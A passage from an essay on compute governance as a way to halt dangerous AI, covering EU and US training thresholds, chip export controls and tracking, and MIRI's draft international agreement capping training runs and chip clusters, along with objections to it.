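All four properties are matters of degree. Smugglers can get chips to excluded buyers, and large sites are much easier to detect than small ones. Sastry and colleagues also admit that some narrow models could be dangerous while needing little compute, and governing chips would do nothing about those models.

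Compute governance has three proposed uses. Governments can use it to learn who is building what, for example by requiring cloud companies to report customers who rent very large numbers of chips. It can also steer chips towards some projects or countries and away from others. Finally, it can help enforce rules, for instance by preventing a risky training run from starting until several parties have approved it.

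Sastry and colleagues list slowing AI down as one of many options, and they disagree among themselves about which options are desirable. Someone can therefore support compute governance and still think relinquishment is a terrible idea. Sastry and colleagues also advise governments to leave alone small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing, such as word processing and weather forecasting. By AI chips they mean high-end data-centre chips, whereas Berglas wanted to limit every processor, including those in office desktops.

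### Thresholds in force

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it seems dangerous enough. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach them.

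California and New York use a threshold ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million a year must publish how they handle catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The figure comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which required developers to report training runs above that size to the federal government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

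None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. GPT-4 is above the European threshold but below the American one, and Grok 4 is above both. xAI could still train a successor with ten times the compute if it met its duties to test and report. A ban could use the same kind of threshold, but the law would have to forbid crossing it.

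### Export controls

American export controls look more like hardware restriction, since they stop some people from having chips. Officials rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,824. Since late 2023, exporters have generally needed a licence to send China a data-centre chip rated at 4,800 or more.

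The policy has changed direction more than once since then. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection, and the government took 25 percent. Newer designs such as Nvidia's Blackwell stayed off limits. Officials hoped that controlled sales would weaken China's drive to make its own chips.

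Congress was less willing to allow chip exports. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill with two limits. Exporters would need a licence for chips above the lower limit and could not sell chips above the higher one to countries of concern. A later version, the AI Overwatch Act, would keep Blackwell-class chips out of China for at least 18 months. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with separate bills on chip-making equipment and chip tracking. The defence bill had not yet passed, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. By then Nvidia had already stopped selling the H200 to China.

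The US government also restricted the renting of chips abroad. A Chinese company that can't import a chip can use one in Malaysia over the internet, and Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate that such access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. A rule of 16 November requires a licence to export chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, which is about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of smuggling.

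Anyone who fears superintelligence would consider that limit generous. At 40 percent of full speed, 750 H100s perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days and 10²⁵ in a little over a year. A Chinese company could train something on the scale of DeepSeek V3 in about four months without a licence. The limit makes sense as a way to keep a lead, but much less sense as a way to prevent a dangerous system from existing.

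Export controls also do little to reduce the total number of chips. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell to American companies whatever it can't sell in China. The controls may make a later treaty harder to negotiate and enforce. Chinese firms have worked harder on their own AI chips since the controls began in 2022, and if they succeed, the United States will have less to offer in a negotiation and inspectors will have more factories to watch. But the controls have given governments experience in measuring chips, licensing them and looking for missing ones, which they would need for any stricter limit.

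### Chips that report where they are

Enforcing limits on chip exports has not gone well so far. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Chip Security Act, the tracking bill now in the defence package, responds to cases like this and would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism might be a location check that times a chip's reply to a trusted server, but it might also be an inspection or just a statement by the company.

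In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

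Nvidia has since made his account easier to believe. It now requires AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, its existing software that can estimate a chip's position from network delays. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia cannot use the software to switch a chip off. The company left this feature out to reassure customers who worry about a hidden kill switch.

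Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds two faults in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill provides for "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors also arrive at short notice. Its one-year deadline is also slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. Rehman has no legal training, but both points are clear from the wording of the bill. A bigger limitation for a halt is that the bill covers only chips in foreign countries, so most of the chips that train the leading American models would be exempt from its reporting requirements.

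Other proposals would change what a chip can do. Training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Sastry and colleagues describe the option of physically limiting the links between chips, so that small groups would work as fast as before but nobody could join them into a very large cluster. This cap is cleverer than Berglas's because it would slow the dangerous use while leaving most others alone. However, researchers are already trying to develop methods of training over slow connections, which could get around the limit.

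### Yudkowsky and Soares

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. It was a bestseller, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that a congressman held up a copy in Congress.

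*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version of the case that MIRI published earlier that year, argues that AI won't stop at human level. Its evidence includes Go, where programs went within about a year from never beating a professional in a match to never losing one. Go is a favourable example because a program can play itself millions of times and the winner is always clear. AI might progress more slowly at running a laboratory or a government.

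Yudkowsky and Soares want every country to put its powerful chips in places that international observers can monitor. Nobody knows how many chips are safe to leave unmonitored, so they suggest starting with a low limit of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Owning more than that without monitoring would be illegal. They would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient AI methods.

This revives hardware restriction but leaves ordinary computers alone. Eight H100s cost about $250,000, and hardly anyone has that many at home.

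### The draft agreement

MIRI spent most of its first two decades on technical research. It began to turn towards policy in 2023, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's Technical Governance Team went into much more detail in November 2025 with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

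The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first Executive Council. A technical body under the council would set the detailed rules, and either country could veto its decisions. The draft's limits on training are far below any in current law. For the last column, the team assumes that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their full speed.

| Compute | Rule | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
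|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, for a new model | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, and developers may use only listed methods | 7 days to 2 years |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP, for a new model | Banned | More than 2 years |
| Over 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned | More than 73 days |

Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the compute the cap would allow, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times. By the team's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many are open-weight and nobody can recall them, so the draft separately limits further training of them. AlphaFold 2 used under 10²² FLOP and would have needed no permission. The technical body could exempt larger projects in medicine or self-driving cars.

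The limit on chips is meant to match. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days, where inspectors would monitor it continuously. A simple calculation shows why the team chose 16. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and training uses 40 percent of that:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

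The team estimates two years instead of five because it assumes 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Both estimates assume that algorithms don't improve. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then after one year 16 chips could do in eight months what takes them two years today. Yudkowsky and Soares's limit of eight chips would double all these times, and the team says its own limit of 16 may have to drop to eight.

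The definition also includes a memory threshold, so that nobody can get round it by using many weaker chips. The threshold is 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of sixteen H100s. An RTX 4090 gaming card has 24 gigabytes, so 54 of them in one building would count as a cluster. The definition wouldn't cover a gamer's computer, but it might cover a small cryptocurrency mining operation.

Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a declared facility and use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Factories could keep making AI chips only if inspectors could track each one. Members could not ordinarily sell AI chips to non-members, and would need permission to sell them any chip made at 28 nanometres or below, including the processors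 in phones and laptops.

The team considered destroying existing chips, as Berglas had proposed. This would give the world much more warning, because a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would have to give up the AI they already use, and because they think monitoring would be enough.

### Research, duration and withdrawal

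The draft would limit knowledge, as Joy wanted, although compute governance was attractive partly because it seemed to make such limits unnecessary. It would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as methods for training across scattered sites and designs for better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited part of this work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

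The team acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but proposes it because developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a developer could match Grok 4 within the cap by early 2031. Scher, one of the draft's four authors, forecast a twentyfold yearly fall a month after the draft came out, which would move that date up to about August 2027. By his estimate, the draft's threefold rate may be too low.

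They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, which would make interviews and whistleblowers a practical way to check for it. They cite as a precedent a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. They acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional when private citizens create the information. The precedent is also awkward because machine learning is a far larger field than bomb design, and most of what the draft would protect is already published.

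The agreement would last as long as the danger does, potentially for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a field of safety research with a record of solving problems over many years, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The world might then build superintelligence in a single, internationally monitored project. These conditions are more specific than those in the 2025 statement, though "consensus" is equally hard to define in both.

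Several terms are meant to limit the harm if a member withdraws. The most worrying case is a country that joins, acquires chip factories while members can trade freely, and then leaves. The United States and China would therefore both have to approve any transfer of chip-making equipment between members, and would consider how likely the buyer was to withdraw. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no member could leave with a large stock. A country that left would lose its access to chips. This might deter a smaller country from leaving, but it would do much less to deter the United States, whose companies design most AI chips, or China, if its own chip industry catches up.

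### The case against the draft

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security company Gladstone AI, think no treaty of this kind will happen. In Shapira's interview with them, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they point out that the Senate would have to ratify it by a two-thirds majority. They also think the United States can't yet verify that China has stopped. They expect an AI disaster that kills many people, followed by a deal directly between the two presidents.

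MIRI's team agrees that the political will doesn't exist, and wants a text ready for when it does. So the disagreement is mostly about verification. The Harrises want verification technology that isn't finished, whereas the draft relies on on-site inspectors and on switching off whatever they can't check. That would probably work at sites inspectors know about, but it wouldn't cover hidden ones, which could use little power. Sixteen H100s draw only about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home electric-car chargers. The team says that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

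Others who want a ban would make it narrower. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, supports banning superintelligence while allowing other AI development to continue, and points to a bill of this kind that Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament in September 2026. It would be much easier to persuade voters and companies to accept this. But a narrower ban again raises the problem of defining superintelligence before anyone has trained it. The draft avoids this problem by banning large training runs of almost every kind, which would also stop many harmless ones.

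The draft would also give governments power they could abuse, since they would track researchers and concentrate computing in a few places. The team replies that the present course is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. That is a fair answer to someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, but someone who thinks it is remote would be accepting a definite loss of freedom to avoid one they consider unlikely.

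The most damaging objection to MIRI's draft comes from its own reasoning. The draft restricts training but lets people keep running existing models, on the grounds that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research. The MIRI team warned that once a model could, limits on training would no longer be enough, and governments would have to monitor what every large group of chips was doing. A year later, Amodei said that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. If he is right, an agreement signed now would need far more intrusive monitoring than MIRI's draft requires. Inspectors would also learn less from counting human researchers, because some of the forbidden research could happen inside a data centre officially used only to answer customers' questions.

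Although the draft agreement is meant to be temporary, it is much closer to Berglas's proposal than to any law now in force. The table compares it with the other main proposals and the current rules.

| Proposal | Target | Instrument | Duration | What would lift it | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Dangerous knowledge in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including AI | Inspection, openness by companies, a code of conduct for scientists | No end stated | No stated test | Everyone |
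| Berglas, 2008 | All powerful processors | A ban on faster chips and, ideally, destruction of existing ones | Decades or centuries | No stated test | Everyone |
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | A voluntary pause, or a government moratorium if that failed | At least six months | Time | All AI developers |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | A prohibition, by unspecified means | No end date | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Everyone |
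| Current thresholds | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union, or 10²⁶ in California and, from 2027, New York | Duties to assess and report risks, with fines | Until legislators change the law | Does not apply, since training stays legal | Developers covered by those laws |
| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, undeclared groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and some research | Inspection, chip tracking, research bans, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of projects | Potentially decades | A proven field of safety research, consensus on its methods and controls on misuse | Member states, with chip embargoes and possible disruption for others |
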